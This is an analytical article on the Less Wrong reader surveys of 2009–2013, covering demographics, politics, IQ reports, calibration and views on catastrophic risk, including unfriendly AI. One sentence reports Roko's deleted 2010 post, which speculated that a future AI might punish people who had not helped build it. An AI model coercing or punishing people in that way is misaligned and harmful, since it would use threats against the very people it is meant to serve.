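# The Less Wrong reader surveys, 2009–2013: who the readers were and what they believed about AI risk

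## What were the surveys, and who answered them?

Less Wrong is a community blog about human reasoning and its errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, founded it in 2009. He had previously written for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. His long series of essays on reasoning, which readers call the Sequences, became the new site's founding texts. Many readers also shared his interests in the danger from advanced AI, radically longer lives, and cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Less Wrong thus became an early gathering place for people worried about AI.

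Scott Alexander, who wrote on Less Wrong as Yvain, surveyed the site's readers in 2009 and then every year from 2011 to 2013. He asked about their backgrounds, politics, religion and IQs, and how likely they thought various large and unusual possibilities were.

### How Yvain collected the answers

Yvain put a questionnaire online, linked to it from a post on the site, and asked everyone who saw the post to answer, including silent readers. *2011 Less Wrong Census Survey* explains that he decided to run the second round after he noticed a comment about "the most recent survey I know of" and realised that survey dated from May 2009. He upvoted anyone who commented to say they had taken the new one, which gave them a point of karma, the score users build up from one another's votes.

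The respondents were self-selected. They saw the post and chose to answer, so they may differ from the whole readership. The karma probably attracted people who cared about their standing on the site. Others were probably put off by the length of the form, which in 2012 had a main part that took ten or fifteen minutes, followed by many optional questions and outside tests.

The 2009 survey drew 166 answers. The 2011 survey drew 1,090 in 33 days, the 2012 survey 1,195 in 23 days and the 2013 survey 1,636 in 40 days. Most people answer early, which limits the effect of the unequal lengths. In 2013, 1,506 answers came in within the first 23 days, about 26% more than in the same time in 2012. Growth between 2011 and 2012 was slower. By the last week of the 2012 survey only about five people a day were answering, and Yvain estimated that another ten days would have brought the total to 1,250 at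 most, or 15% above 2011. Yvain ran one more survey in 2014, and other people took over from 2016. *2022 Survey Results* lists turnouts of 1,503 in 2014, 3,083 in 2016 and about 300 in 2017.

Yvain analyzed the answers in SPSS, a statistics package, and warned readers in 2009 that he was no statistician. He published the raw data each time, leaving out people who wanted to stay private. According to his write-up, *Survey Results*, he removed 12 people in 2009. He removed 160 in 2011, and the 117 he removed in 2012 included some who had simply skipped the privacy question. In 2013 more than 90% of respondents let him publish their answers. He also reordered the rows so that nobody could match the first row to the first "I took it" comment. This gave little protection, because other answers could still identify people. While he was drafting the 2012 survey, one reader pointed out that a karma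 score alone could identify many people, and another rebuked the first for exposing somebody's answers to prove it.

### Lurkers, turnover and the people who never answered

Yvain didn't claim to know how many people the surveys missed, and the number is hard to estimate. In 2011 he forgot to ask whether respondents had an account on the site. In *2011 Survey Results* he could work out only that 519 of the 1,090 respondents had posted something, because 165 gave their karma as zero and another 406 skipped the question. In 2012 he asked directly, and about 46% were lurkers, people who read the site without posting or commenting. In 2013 the share was 49%. Only about a hundred respondents in each of those two years had written for Main, the site's front section, and that number hardly changed while the other groups grew.

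Turnover was also high. Of the 2012 respondents, 39% said they had taken an earlier survey and 47% said they hadn't. Yvain roughly estimated that 500 had answered in 2011, 400 had been around then but hadn't answered, and 300 were newcomers. About three quarters of those who had written for Main had taken the previous survey, compared with about a quarter of the lurkers. So the averages can shift from one year to the next because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind.

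In 2012 Yvain also concluded that he had reached only a small sample of the people who could fairly call themselves Less Wrongers. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, but only about 600 survey respondents had ever commented. Roughly 800 active commenters had therefore either left the site or ignored the survey. Yvain knew people deeply involved in the community who hadn't heard of the survey until he mentioned it in person. One spent her time in the site's chat channel, and another mostly went to meetups. The samples are probably weakest on people who were more attached to the community and its gatherings than to the website.

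These totals counted casual readers and veterans equally. To tell them apart, one reader of the 2011 results built a measure called strength of membership. It averages karma, the share of the Sequences a person had read, and time in the community, after putting all three on a common scale. The reader compared this score with the other answers of 822 respondents and counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. Committed members were no older than casual ones and no more likely to be men. They were more likely to be atheists and to be consequentialists, people who judge acts by their outcomes. They were also more often libertarian and less often socialist, but that difference came almost entirely from time in the community and disappeared when the reader left it out of the score.

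### Age, sex, religion and work

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 |
| Women | 3% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Men | 96.4% | 89% | 89.2% | 88.8% |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| White, not Hispanic | 93.6% | 86% | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| Atheist, not spiritual | 81.7% | 73.5% | 74.3% | 71.1% |
| Atheist, spiritual | 3% | 9.9% | 9% | 8.1% |
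| Consequentialist | 73.4% | 62.4% | 62% | 64.1% |
| Liberal | 38.4% | 34.5% | 36% | 35.5% |
| Libertarian | 45% | 32.3% | 30.3% | 26.7% |
| Socialist | 12.3% | 26.6% | 27.5% | 30.7% |
| Conservative | 4.3% | 2.8% | 3% | 3.9% |
| Communist | 0% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The 2009 percentages for race, religion, morals and politics aren't directly comparable with later ones, because Yvain divided by the number of people who gave a readable answer in 2009 and mostly by all respondents in later years. For example, consequentialists were 73.4% of those who gave a readable answer in 2009 but only 57% of all 166 respondents, so the table's fall to 62.4% in 2011 becomes a rise if the 2009 figure counts everybody. The 2009 form also had no option for virtue ethics (the view that puts good character first), which 14% chose in 2011. The table's two figures for consequentialism therefore can't show a trend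 in moral views.

The political shift also holds up under the same check. Only 138 people gave usable political answers in 2009, as some sent manifestos instead. Among usable answers in each survey, the libertarian share went from 45% to 33%, 31% and then 27%, while the socialist share went from 12% to 28%, 28% and then 31%. The reader who devised the membership score plausibly suggested that the old-timers leaned libertarian because *Overcoming Bias* did, and that the site had probably since attracted more people from outside the United States, who were more likely to call themselves socialists.

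The typical respondent was a man in his mid-twenties who didn't believe in God, though about six in ten respondents had grown up in families that did. Roughly four in ten were students in each survey from 2011 on. Computing was the most common profession. In 2013, 31% worked in practical computing and another 6.5% in academic computer science outside AI, while 8.5% were mathematicians and 7.8% were engineers. Only 43 respondents worked in AI itself in 2011, 39 in 2012 and 47 in 2013, and their share of the sample fell from 3.9% to 2.9% over those years. The survey answers about AI risk are therefore mostly the opinions of interested people outside the field.

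Yvain added a question about country after a respondent asked for one in 2011. In both 2012 and 2013, about 55% of respondents lived in the United States and a little under 9% in Britain, followed by Canada, Australia and Germany. Finland had the most respondents relative to its population, with one for every 155,000 people in 2013, but that was only 35 people.

How respondents had found the site changed more than their ages did. Those who had been around since the *Overcoming Bias* days numbered 302 in 2011, 265 in 2012 and 285 in 2013, but their share fell from 28% to 17% as the sample grew. Yudkowsky was publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction that also teaches rational thinking, and the share of respondents who came to the site through it rose from 18% in 2011 to 22% in 2012 and 24%, or 400 people, in 2013. Links from other blogs brought in a steady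 23% or so, and the most common single source among them was *Common Sense Atheism*. Many newcomers didn't go on to read the Sequences, the site's founding texts. About a quarter of respondents had read all or nearly all of them, but in 2012 one in twelve hadn't known they existed before taking the survey.

### The trouble with the political labels

The question on politics annoyed respondents more reliably than any other. In 2011 Yvain offered five labels and explained them with examples. "Liberal" meant socially permissive and in favour of more taxes and more redistribution, like the US Democratic Party or the UK Labour Party. "Socialist" meant in favour of high taxes and major redistribution, as in the Scandinavian countries.

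Respondents immediately complained about the political categories in comments on the *2011 Less Wrong Census Survey*. One objected that Scandinavia has social democracy, not socialism, and that an admirer of Sweden and an advocate of public ownership would have to tick the same box. Another thought that only an American could have written the definitions. Some wanted options for libertarian socialists or reactionaries. One respondent was socially permissive but had no opinion on redistribution, and every option combined a position on both.

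Yvain refused to add an "other" box. He replied that he had never meant to look at individual answers, only to have the software count them, so anyone who wrote in a private philosophy was more or less wasting a vote. When the complaints returned in 2012, he also objected that a new question would break the comparison with earlier years. A reader proposed asking both the old question and a new one. Yvain doubted the new version would draw fewer complaints but agreed to try it, and then added a third question with a much longer list of labels.

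On the old politics question in 2012, 36% of respondents chose liberal, 30% libertarian and 27.5% socialist. The new question offered progressive, libertarian, reactionary, conservative, communist and other, and 36% chose progressive, 23.5% libertarian and 13% "other". The libertarian share was about a fifth smaller with the new set of options. On the long list, the most common label was left-libertarian at 8.6%, just ahead of progressive, plain libertarian and pragmatist. Another 29 people called themselves futarchists, after Hanson's proposal to use betting markets to choose policies.

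On the long list in 2013, progressives came first at 12.6%, followed by social democrats at 9.5%, left-libertarians at 8.7% and socialists at 8.2%. Yvain also asked Americans about party registration that year, and 226 were registered as Democrats, 58 as Republicans, 31 with the Libertarian Party and 447 with no party. Many readers who called themselves libertarian evidently had no attachment to the party of that name, and some were comfortable with a welfare state. Respondents in 2013 gave a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, an average rating of 3.8 on a scale from 1 (not at all favourable) to 5 (very favourable).

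The 2012 survey gave reactionaries their own option, over the objection of a reader who expected it to split an already tiny conservative vote. On the six-option question, 30 people (2.5%) chose it, slightly more than the 24 who chose "conservative". In 2013 there were 40 reactionaries (2.4%), but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the 2013 figure comes from the long list, where a quarter of respondents gave no answer. On the 2012 long list, 19 people identified with Mencius Moldbug, the pen name of Curtis Yarvin, the best-known neoreactionary writer.

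### The arguments over women and over neoreaction

Members first discussed the figures on sex. One reader of the 2009 results was disappointed by the lack of diversity and worried that such a young group, with so many programmers and engineers, might become an echo chamber, confident about fields it didn't know. Another commenter on *Survey Results* suspected that the shortage of women was self-perpetuating and suggested that the women already reading should write more posts. The post "Sayeth the Girl" linked to the results in July 2009. Commenters on a later post, "Of Gender and Rationality", repeatedly linked to the 2009 and 2011 figures, the last time in January 2014.

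Yvain called the 2011 numbers "abysmally male-dominated", even though women's share had nearly tripled since 2009. That increase is measured from a 2009 sample that included only five women. The 2011, 2012 and 2013 samples included 92, 120 and 161 women, and their share stayed between 8% and 10%.

He tested his guesses that the women who came to the site were younger and newer to it than the men, and more often readers of the Harry Potter story. In 2012 the women's mean age was practically the same as the men's. Women made up 14% of those who had come through the story and 10% of respondents overall, a minor difference. He reported that women had been on the site for an average of 21 months and men for 39. He was surprised that this gap wasn't statistically significant and wondered whether he had made a mistake. He probably had, because the average for all respondents was under 27 months,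 which is impossible if the men, who were nine tenths of them, averaged 39.

RationalWiki, a wiki devoted to criticising pseudoscience, is more hostile to the site. Its article *LessWrong* cites the 2012 survey when it describes the site's culture as that of "predominately male, middle-class internet-libertarians". The survey clearly supports "predominately male" but gives little support to "libertarians", because liberals outnumbered libertarians in 2012, and liberals and socialists together outnumbered them two to one. The published results have no question on class. The article also describes the site's demographics as narrow and only slightly improved over the years, citing the 2009 results. One survey can't show a change over time, but the later ones support the description reasonably well.

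RationalWiki's more serious charge is that neoreactionaries, members of an online far-right movement that rejects democracy and social equality, "largely incubated" on Less Wrong and *Overcoming Bias*. It cites no survey for this. After the 2012 results came out, a newcomer mentioned finding Less Wrong on a map of neoreactionary websites. A regular replied that, according to the survey, neoreactionaries were a very small percentage of respondents and progressives were the largest group, but was still puzzled to have heard the same description elsewhere.

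Another reader offered an explanation based on base rates. If a society had 10 neoreactionaries and 10,000 liberals, and 5 of the neoreactionaries and 500 of the liberals read Less Wrong, neoreactionaries would be only about 1% of the readers. But half of all neoreactionaries would read the site, and they might think of it as theirs. The regular replied that this could explain how neoreactionaries saw Less Wrong but not how liberals saw it, since outsiders would encounter the readers in their actual proportions. Others pointed to the site's libertarian streak, its interest in evolutionary psychology, and old threads that had been sympathetic to pick-up artists.

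The base-rate argument seems right about what the surveys can settle. They measure what share of Less Wrong's readers were neoreactionaries, while the claim about incubation concerns what share of neoreactionaries had been Less Wrong readers. Forty people are few among 1,636 but might be a lot for a small movement. The same distinction matters in a later dispute about press coverage. The technology site TechCrunch had mentioned in passing that neoreactionaries sometimes "crop-up on tech hangouts", and *Reliable Sources*, an essay on the Wikipedia editor David Gerard, accused him of using that one sentence to tie the rationalists to neoreaction in the public mind. A reader who admired the essay still thought it understated the link. The TechCrunch remark was about where neoreactionaries turned up, so it could be true even if few Less Wrong readers were neoreactionaries.

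Some members wanted to use the surveys to answer the site's critics. In 2010 Yudkowsky had deleted a post by a user called Roko, who speculated that a future AI might punish people who had failed to help build it, and critics had mocked the site for the deletion ever since. During planning for the 2012 survey, one reader asked for a question about the deletion so that members could show outsiders that most of them disagreed with it. Yvain preferred to leave the subject alone and did not include the question.

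One result from the 2013 survey does not fully support either side. Yvain asked respondents to rate "human biodiversity", a label for the belief that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, and a favourite theme of neoreactionaries. The mean rating among 1,305 people was 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for feminism and 3.6 for social justice. But at least a quarter of those who answered gave it 4 or more, which suggests they viewed the idea somewhat favourably. That is roughly ten times the share who called themselves reactionaries.

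## How far can the IQ scores and probability estimates be trusted?

Yvain asked respondents for their IQs, and readers argued about the answers every year. IQ tests usually have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, so only about one person in 200 scores 138 or more. The mean reported IQ was 146 in 2009, 140 in 2011, 138.7 in 2012 and 138.2 in 2013. Most people left the question blank. Only 382 gave a score in 2012 and 506 in 2013, a little under a third of the sample each time.

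### The first doubts

The IQs in *Survey Results* ranged from 120 to 180, with a median of 141.5, and Yvain warned that they were self-reported. The public data for 2009 contain only 66 usable scores. One commenter calculated that the median would put the typical respondent at the 99.7th percentile and doubted that any public blog was that elite. Another compared the scores to the weights people on a bodybuilding forum say they can lift.

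Respondents could also have reported inflated scores honestly. At least one had taken a test with a standard deviation of 24. A score of 141.5 on such a test is about 1.7 standard deviations above average, equivalent to 126 on the usual scale. Many tests also measure poorly above 140, and one respondent's examiner had warned that the test was inaccurate above 150. More than half of the 66 scores were multiples of five, compared with about a fifth expected by chance, so many people were probably rounding their scores or remembering them imprecisely.

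### Yvain's cross-checks

In 2012 Yvain sought more reliable numbers by asking for scores on the SAT and ACT, the two American university admission tests, and inviting people to take an online IQ test. According to *2012 Survey Results*, 321 people averaged 1,486 out of 1,600 on the SAT, 207 averaged 32.7 out of 36 on the ACT, and 378 averaged 125.6 on the online test. Yvain used conversion tables from the web to convert the SAT average to an IQ of 144 and the ACT average to 143. He trusted the online test least, because it agreed poorly with the other measures and respondents had complained that it behaved oddly. But even that test's average was above 125, and he concluded that the true average was "somewhere in the 130s".

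The SAT conversion was the weak point because, as a commenter noticed, Yvain's table applied to tests taken before a rescaling in the mid-1990s that raised typical scores. By 2012 a student at the 97th percentile in both mathematics and reading would get about 1,490, and the 97th percentile corresponds to an IQ of 128. That estimate is probably a little low, because fewer than 3% of students do that well in both sections at once. Some older respondents had also taken the harder, earlier test, but three quarters of the 2012 sample were 31 or younger, so the newer scale is right for most respondents.

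Another reason to lower the estimate is that SAT scores and IQs are imperfectly correlated, at roughly 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). People who score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the SAT therefore average only about 2 above the mean on an IQ test (2.5 × 0.8), which is an IQ of 130 rather than the 137.5 given by a direct conversion. Yvain, writing as Scott Alexander, accepted both corrections years later in *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*. He went back to the 2014 Less Wrong survey, where the mean reported IQ was 138 and the mean SAT score was 1,446. The old conversion had turned that SAT score into an IQ of 140, and the corrected one gave 132.

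Respondents' self-reported IQs were also a poor guide to how they would do on the online test. Only 121 people in the public data had given both scores, and a reader found that the correlation between the two was just 0.2. Yvain had correctly reported the relationship as statistically significant, but a significant correlation can still be very weak. The correlation was 0.45 among people with positive karma and slightly negative among the rest. Some of the weakness is to be expected, since nearly everyone scored in a narrow band near the top, where small errors easily change the order, and the test wasn't designed to separate people above about 135.

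In 2013 Yvain asked readers for their score on their most recent professional IQ test, excluding internet tests, and asked which test it was. One reader, who thought dubious tests had inflated the earlier figures, gave a 75% chance that the new mean would be 137 or less, but it was 138.2. Yvain then selected 101 people who had taken a test after the age of 15 from a source he considered reputable: a named scientific test, a school, hospital or psychologist, or an official exam run by Mensa, the high-IQ society. Their average was 139, or 138 without the Mensa exams, and he said the numbers "should be presumed accurate".

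The subgroup is good evidence that bad internet tests didn't create the high average. It can't show much about the other 94% of respondents, because the 101 were people who had taken a proper test, remembered the result and chose to report it. Yvain also couldn't check that they remembered correctly. Even good tests have limits at the top of the scale. Yvain later found that about 150 people in the 2014 survey who named well-known tests averaged 140, about ten points higher than their SAT scores predicted, and he decided to count even official scores above 135 as 135.

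### The people who gave no score

The most persistent objection was that people with high IQs are more likely to have taken a test, to remember the result and to mention it. If so, people who didn't give an IQ should have scored lower on other tests than those who did. A commenter compared the two groups in the 2012 data and found no significant difference in ACT or SAT scores. Another reader repeated the SAT comparison in 2013 and got the same result.

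This is a fair reply, but it covers only people who reported an admission test. Someone who disliked all their scores could have left every box empty, and many respondents from outside the United States had never taken either test. If the 32% who gave an IQ in 2012 really did average 138.7, and the 68% who gave none averaged 125, the average for the whole sample would be 0.32 × 138.7 + 0.68 × 125, or about 129. One sceptic assumed that everyone who didn't answer had an IQ of 100 and got 112, but that seems far too low for a group with so many programmers, mathematicians and graduate students.

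Better evidence came from outside Less Wrong. In a 2023 online survey, Spencer Greenberg of Clearer Thinking gave about 3,700 people a set of cognitive tests and asked about their past scores. Those who remembered their SAT result averaged 116 on his tests, and those who had taken the SAT but forgotten the result averaged 104. People who reported an earlier IQ score gave an average of 131 but got 114 on his tests, while the whole sample averaged 110. Of the 21-point gap between the average reported score and the whole sample's tested average, selection accounted for about 4 points and wrong numbers for about 17. The reported scores were more reliable for ranking people than for showing their actual IQ, with a correlation of 0.54 between reported and tested IQ.

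Half of Greenberg's sample were paid online workers, who may have relied on worse tests than Less Wrong readers did, so the 17 points can't be applied directly to them. Alexander guessed that the 2014 Less Wrong sample averaged about 128, a number he picked between the SAT estimate and a rougher one based on education, which he admitted he had only eyeballed. The upper 120s seems the most reasonable estimate for the earlier surveys too, since their SAT averages were similar or slightly higher. That would still put the average respondent in roughly the top 4% of the population.

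### Was the site in decline?

Some members worried more that the scores were falling than that they were too high. After the 2012 survey, one reader calculated that Less Wrong's average IQ had fallen by 7.2 points since 2009, or about two a year. The reader took 132 as the threshold for giftedness and concluded that the site had lost 52% of its giftedness. That percentage depends on the threshold, and the same fall is 16% when measured from the population average of 100.

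Another reader fitted a straight line to all 743 individual scores from the first three surveys. The line fell by 1.9 points a year, and chance alone would very rarely produce a slope that steep. But the date of the survey explained only 2% of the variance, so nearly all the variation was between people who had answered the same survey. The average may really have fallen, even though the date someone answered is almost no help in predicting their score.

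The better argument against a decline is that most of the drop happened between the first two surveys, and the first had only 66 usable scores. The change from 2012 to 2013 was half a point, which could easily be chance. If the trend had continued, the mean would have been about 134.5 by late 2014, but it was 138. One commenter also asked why anyone was mourning the drop. If the early scores were inflated, the drop could just mean that people were exaggerating less.

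Other comparisons gave no sign that newcomers were lowering the site's average IQ. In 2012 the 107 users with the most karma reported an average IQ of 138.5, practically the same as everyone else. Readers who had arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* had about the same scores as the rest. In 2013 there was a weak negative correlation (−0.16) between IQ and minutes per day spent on the site. One reader took this to mean that clever people left sooner, but minutes per day don't show how long someone remained a reader.

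The IQ figures don't measure the quality of the posts, which is what some members were really complaining about. One respondent in 2012 described the site as "Dying" and thought more than half of its content was social games and worse.

### Confidence and calibration

The surveys also asked for many probabilities, so it matters whether respondents could judge their own uncertainty. A person is well calibrated if things they are 70% sure of turn out to be true about 70% of the time. Each year Yvain asked one factual question, then asked respondents how likely their answer was to be within a stated margin of the correct one.

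The first two results were encouraging, as respondents were only slightly underconfident. In 2009 Yvain asked when Thomas Edison patented the light bulb. Respondents were on average 27% sure that their answers were within five years of the right date, and 30% were correct. Yvain suspected that the few who gave the exact year with 100% confidence might have looked it up. In 2011 he asked when Isaac Newton published the *Principia*. Average confidence was 34%, and 42% were right, but more than a quarter of those who claimed to be 100% sure were wrong.

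In 2012 Yvain asked for the birth year of Thomas Bayes, the clergyman behind Bayes' theorem, to within 20 years. Respondents' average confidence was again 34%, but only about one in six was right. In 2013 he asked for the population of Europe, to within 10%, and 19% of respondents were right.

| Stated confidence | Right in 2012 | Right in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 15% | 12% |
| About 30% | 11% | 18% |
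| About 50% | 17% | 15% |
| About 70% | 26% | 21% |
| About 80% | 36% | 36% |
| About 90% | 60% | 49% |
| Close to 100% | 86% | 100% |

Yvain called the 2012 calibration results "atrocious". He hoped that casual readers were to blame, but about 210 people with at least two years in the community and 100 karma did just as badly. In 2013 he found that 162 people who had read most of the Sequences and had more than 500 karma were no better. A reader who rechecked the 2012 data found overlapping brackets and some answers entered as fractions instead of percentages. Correcting these problems hardly changed the results. Of the 110 people who were about 50% sure of their answer, 19 (17%) were right.

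Several commenters thought Yvain was concluding too much from one question. Someone who answers a hundred questions, is 50% sure of each, and gets fifty right is perfectly calibrated. But if a thousand similar people answer only one of the questions that person got wrong because it was misleading, nearly all of them will get it wrong while feeling 50% sure, and they will look very overconfident. A question that is easier than it looks will make the same people seem underconfident. Asking more people doesn't remove the error, because the question misleads them all in the same way. Only asking more questions would average it out.

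The question about Bayes' birth year probably misled some respondents. The median guess was 1780, almost eighty years late. Bayes' essay was published after his death, when he would have been 62, so anyone who knew roughly when it came out and pictured an author in his thirties would guess too late. The question about Europe's population had a similar problem. Some respondents probably gave the population of the European Union, about 508 million, but Yvain wanted 739 million. Others ignored the instruction to answer in millions, and he had to delete 40 answers and reinterpret more.

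But the objection that one hard question can't prove overconfidence also applies to the good results of 2009 and 2011, since one easy question can't prove that Less Wrong had corrected its readers' overconfidence.

More evidence comes from a small prize game at the end of the 2013 survey, in which respondents could cooperate, which raised the value of the prize, or defect, which improved their own chance of winning it. Yvain asked them for a range that they were 90% sure contained the share who would cooperate. The actual share was 71.6%, and only 346 of 647 ranges (53.5%) included it. This was also a single question, and the average range ended at 72.0%, so some people may have missed narrowly. Still, respondents were probably overconfident on hard questions, since three questions in two years gave similar results. Three questions are too few to show how overconfident they were, let alone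 to correct their estimates about the year 2100.

The probabilities had more mundane problems too. In 2011 some people entered ".01", and Yvain couldn't tell whether they meant 1% or a hundredth of 1%. His spreadsheet also rounded very small numbers. The median is usually a better guide than the mean to the typical respondent's view, because a few high answers can pull up the mean when most people think something unlikely. In 2012, for example, the mean probability that we live in a computer simulation was 25%, but the median was 10%.

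Most of the average probability estimates in 2011 were within a point or two of those in 2009, although the sample was more than six times larger. The surveys therefore seem to have recorded this group's opinions reasonably well, but this doesn't show whether the opinions were accurate forecasts.

### Did committed members reason better?

The 2012 survey also included a broader test of rationality. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation close to Less Wrong, contributed five questions based on well-known experiments on reasoning errors. Its analyst compared the answers with published results, and compared committed members with casual readers. To measure commitment, the analyst added meetup attendance and type of site use to the earlier strength-of-membership score. About 1,100 people answered at least one question.

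- The first question was a logic puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her.
- The second offered $55 today or $75 in 60 days. Taking the money now implies an extreme preference for the present.
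- The third asked whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60% of the babies born were girls. The small one would, because percentages swing more in small samples.
- The fourth asked respondents to choose between three migraine drugs. Drug C was plainly worse than drug B and was there as a decoy, to make B look better than A.
- The fifth had respondents draw a random number and then guess the height of the tallest redwood. The analyst measured how far the number pulled the guesses, a bias known as anchoring.

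| | Earlier study | All respondents | Least committed third | Most committed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the marriage puzzle | 13% | 46% | 31% | 58% |
| Waited for the $75 | about 47% | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| Chose the small hospital | 22% | 84% | 75% | 93% |
| Chose drug A | no figure | 49% | 44% | 57% |
| Rise in guess per extra foot in the random number | 0.55 ft | 0.14 ft | 0.09 ft | 0.17 ft |

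The anchoring figures cover only respondents in the United States, since people elsewhere might have struggled to estimate in feet. Respondents did better than the original subjects on all four questions that allowed a comparison. The comparison is rough for anchoring, because the earlier study didn't show people that the number was random, and studies that did show this found anchoring effects of around 0.3. Committed members did clearly better than other respondents on the marriage, hospital and drug questions. The differences on the other two questions were small enough to be chance.

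Intelligence could explain such a pattern, so the analyst adjusted for IQ, SAT and ACT scores. The gap on the marriage puzzle shrank only from 27 points to 24, and the gap on the hospital question from 18 to 16. This makes it less likely that intelligence is the whole explanation, but it still could be, because the scores were noisy and often missing, and adjusting for a poor measure of intelligence removes only part of its influence.

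The drug question is the weakest of the three. The survey had no group that chose between only drugs A and B, so there is no way to tell whether the decoy changed people's choices. Drug A was also a reasonable choice on its merits. It cost $250 a year more than B and prevented 20 more migraines, which is $12.50 for each three-hour attack avoided. Committed members may simply have been more willing to do that calculation.

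Familiarity with the questions could also explain the gap. The analyst had tried to choose errors that Less Wrong hadn't discussed in detail, but one reader thought the marriage puzzle had already appeared on the site. Even if the gap reflected a real difference in reasoning, the survey couldn't show whether the site had improved its readers' reasoning or better reasoners had chosen to stay.

A different critic suspected that the explanation was effort, since the survey was long and had no time limit, and people who cared about Less Wrong might have thought harder about each question. Another reader tested this by counting blank answers, on the theory that people who rush also skip more questions. Those who solved the marriage puzzle left an average of 16.7 items blank, and those who got it wrong left 17.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Blank answers are a crude measure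 of effort, however, because someone can answer every question and still rush through a trick question.

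## What did respondents believe about AI, the Singularity and global catastrophe?

Yvain asked respondents three main questions about the future. They estimated the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. From 2011 on, they also chose the disaster they thought most likely to kill that many by 2100. They guessed the year of the Singularity, the predicted point when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes very fast. Yvain didn't ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe in any of these questions, and the published results don't include one.

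### The chance of reaching 2100

In all four surveys, the median respondent put the chance of humanity reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone at 80%. The mean was 73.1% in 2009, 67.6% in 2011, 71.1% in 2012 and 72.9% in 2013. Opinions varied widely. In 2011, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 50% or lower, and another quarter put it at 90% or higher.

Many of these numbers were probably guesses, and the respondents tended to be overconfident on hard questions. A mathematician who commented on *2011 Less Wrong Census Survey* said they had no idea how to compute such probabilities and could feel their "affective heuristics generating random near-the-ballpark numbers".

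The 72.9% listed in the 2013 results as "P(Global catastrophic risk)" is almost certainly the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The earlier forms had similarly misleading labels. In 2011 a respondent asked whether "p(xrisk)" shouldn't be "p(NOT xrisk)", and another made the same complaint about the 2012 form, but Yvain reported the answers in both years as the chance of survival. When he asked readers for changes in *2013 Census/Survey*, he described the new draft as "so far exactly the same as last year's". Some respondents may have read only the label and entered the chance of catastrophe instead. Because most people thought survival likely, such mistakes would have lowered the mean and made the group look more pessimistic than it was.

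The label matters more for the correlations, which were with the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. Ozy, who helped Yvain with the 2013 analysis, read them the other way and thought it weird that people who believed in radically longer lives or in the simulation hypothesis seemed slightly less likely to believe in global catastrophe. The correlations (−0.11 and −0.10) mean that these people were slightly more worried than the rest. That fits the 2012 results, in which Yvain found that belief in catastrophic risk correlated with the same group of unusual beliefs. People who were surer of man-made global warming were slightly more hopeful about 2100 (+0.16). All these relationships are tiny, comparable to the correlation of 0.10 between height and hopefulness.

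Yvain may have misread the label himself in 2011. *2011 Survey Results* reported that people who saw a high risk were more likely to believe in aliens, and that the previous survey had found the same. But *Survey Results* had reported that people who believed in aliens were more likely to expect humanity to survive. Yvain explained that earlier result by the Great Filter, the idea that something stops nearly all life from spreading through space. If the universe is empty, the obstacle may be a catastrophe that still lies ahead of us. If he read the 2011 column backwards, his two results on aliens agree, and so do the 2011 and 2013 results on global warming.

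### Pandemics ahead of AI

The surveys used "unfriendly AI" to mean a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare. It was the second most common choice of disaster in 2011 and the third most common in 2012 and 2013.

| Disaster most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23% | 22.8% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
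| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10.7% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

The 2011 write-up lists environmental collapse at 12.3%, but this must be an error, since 145 votes out of 1,090 is 13.3%. Natural and engineered pandemics together received 26% of the vote in 2011 and almost a third in 2012 and 2013.

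The number of people who named AI fell from 180 in 2011 to 160 in 2012, although the sample had grown. Chance alone would produce a drop that large less than one time in twenty. The drop may reflect a change in who took the survey rather than less worry about AI, since committed members named AI more often than casual readers, and old-timers from the *Overcoming Bias* days made up a smaller share of the 2012 sample.

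Multiplying the share of respondents who named AI by the average chance of catastrophe doesn't give the group's probability of an AI catastrophe, because each person could name only one disaster. For 2012, the product is 13.5% of 28.9%, or about 4%. To see the problem, suppose everyone gave an engineered pandemic a 12% chance, AI 10% and everything else 8%. Nobody would name AI, so the product would be zero, even though they all thought AI had a one in ten chance of killing nearly everybody. If everyone instead gave AI 5% and each of the other seven disasters 3%, everyone would name AI and the product would be 26%, about five times what anybody believed.

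A respondent could also rank AI below pandemics and still think it the more important problem, partly because the question covered only catastrophes before 2100. One commenter pointed out that someone who thinks advanced AI unlikely before 2100 would hardly choose it as the most likely catastrophe by then. Another thought unfriendly AI depended on a breakthrough nobody could date, while an engineered pandemic might be possible soon. The same commenter still valued the work of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's AI risk organisation, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. They thought the problem was hard and that it would be too late to start on it when the danger was close.

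Some members also hoped that a friendly AI, one whose goals fit human welfare, would protect people from the other catastrophes on the list. One of them thought it consistent to believe that other disasters were more likely than AI to kill us and that friendly AI was the best way to prevent them. Reading about pandemics might even make someone with that view more enthusiastic about AI research.

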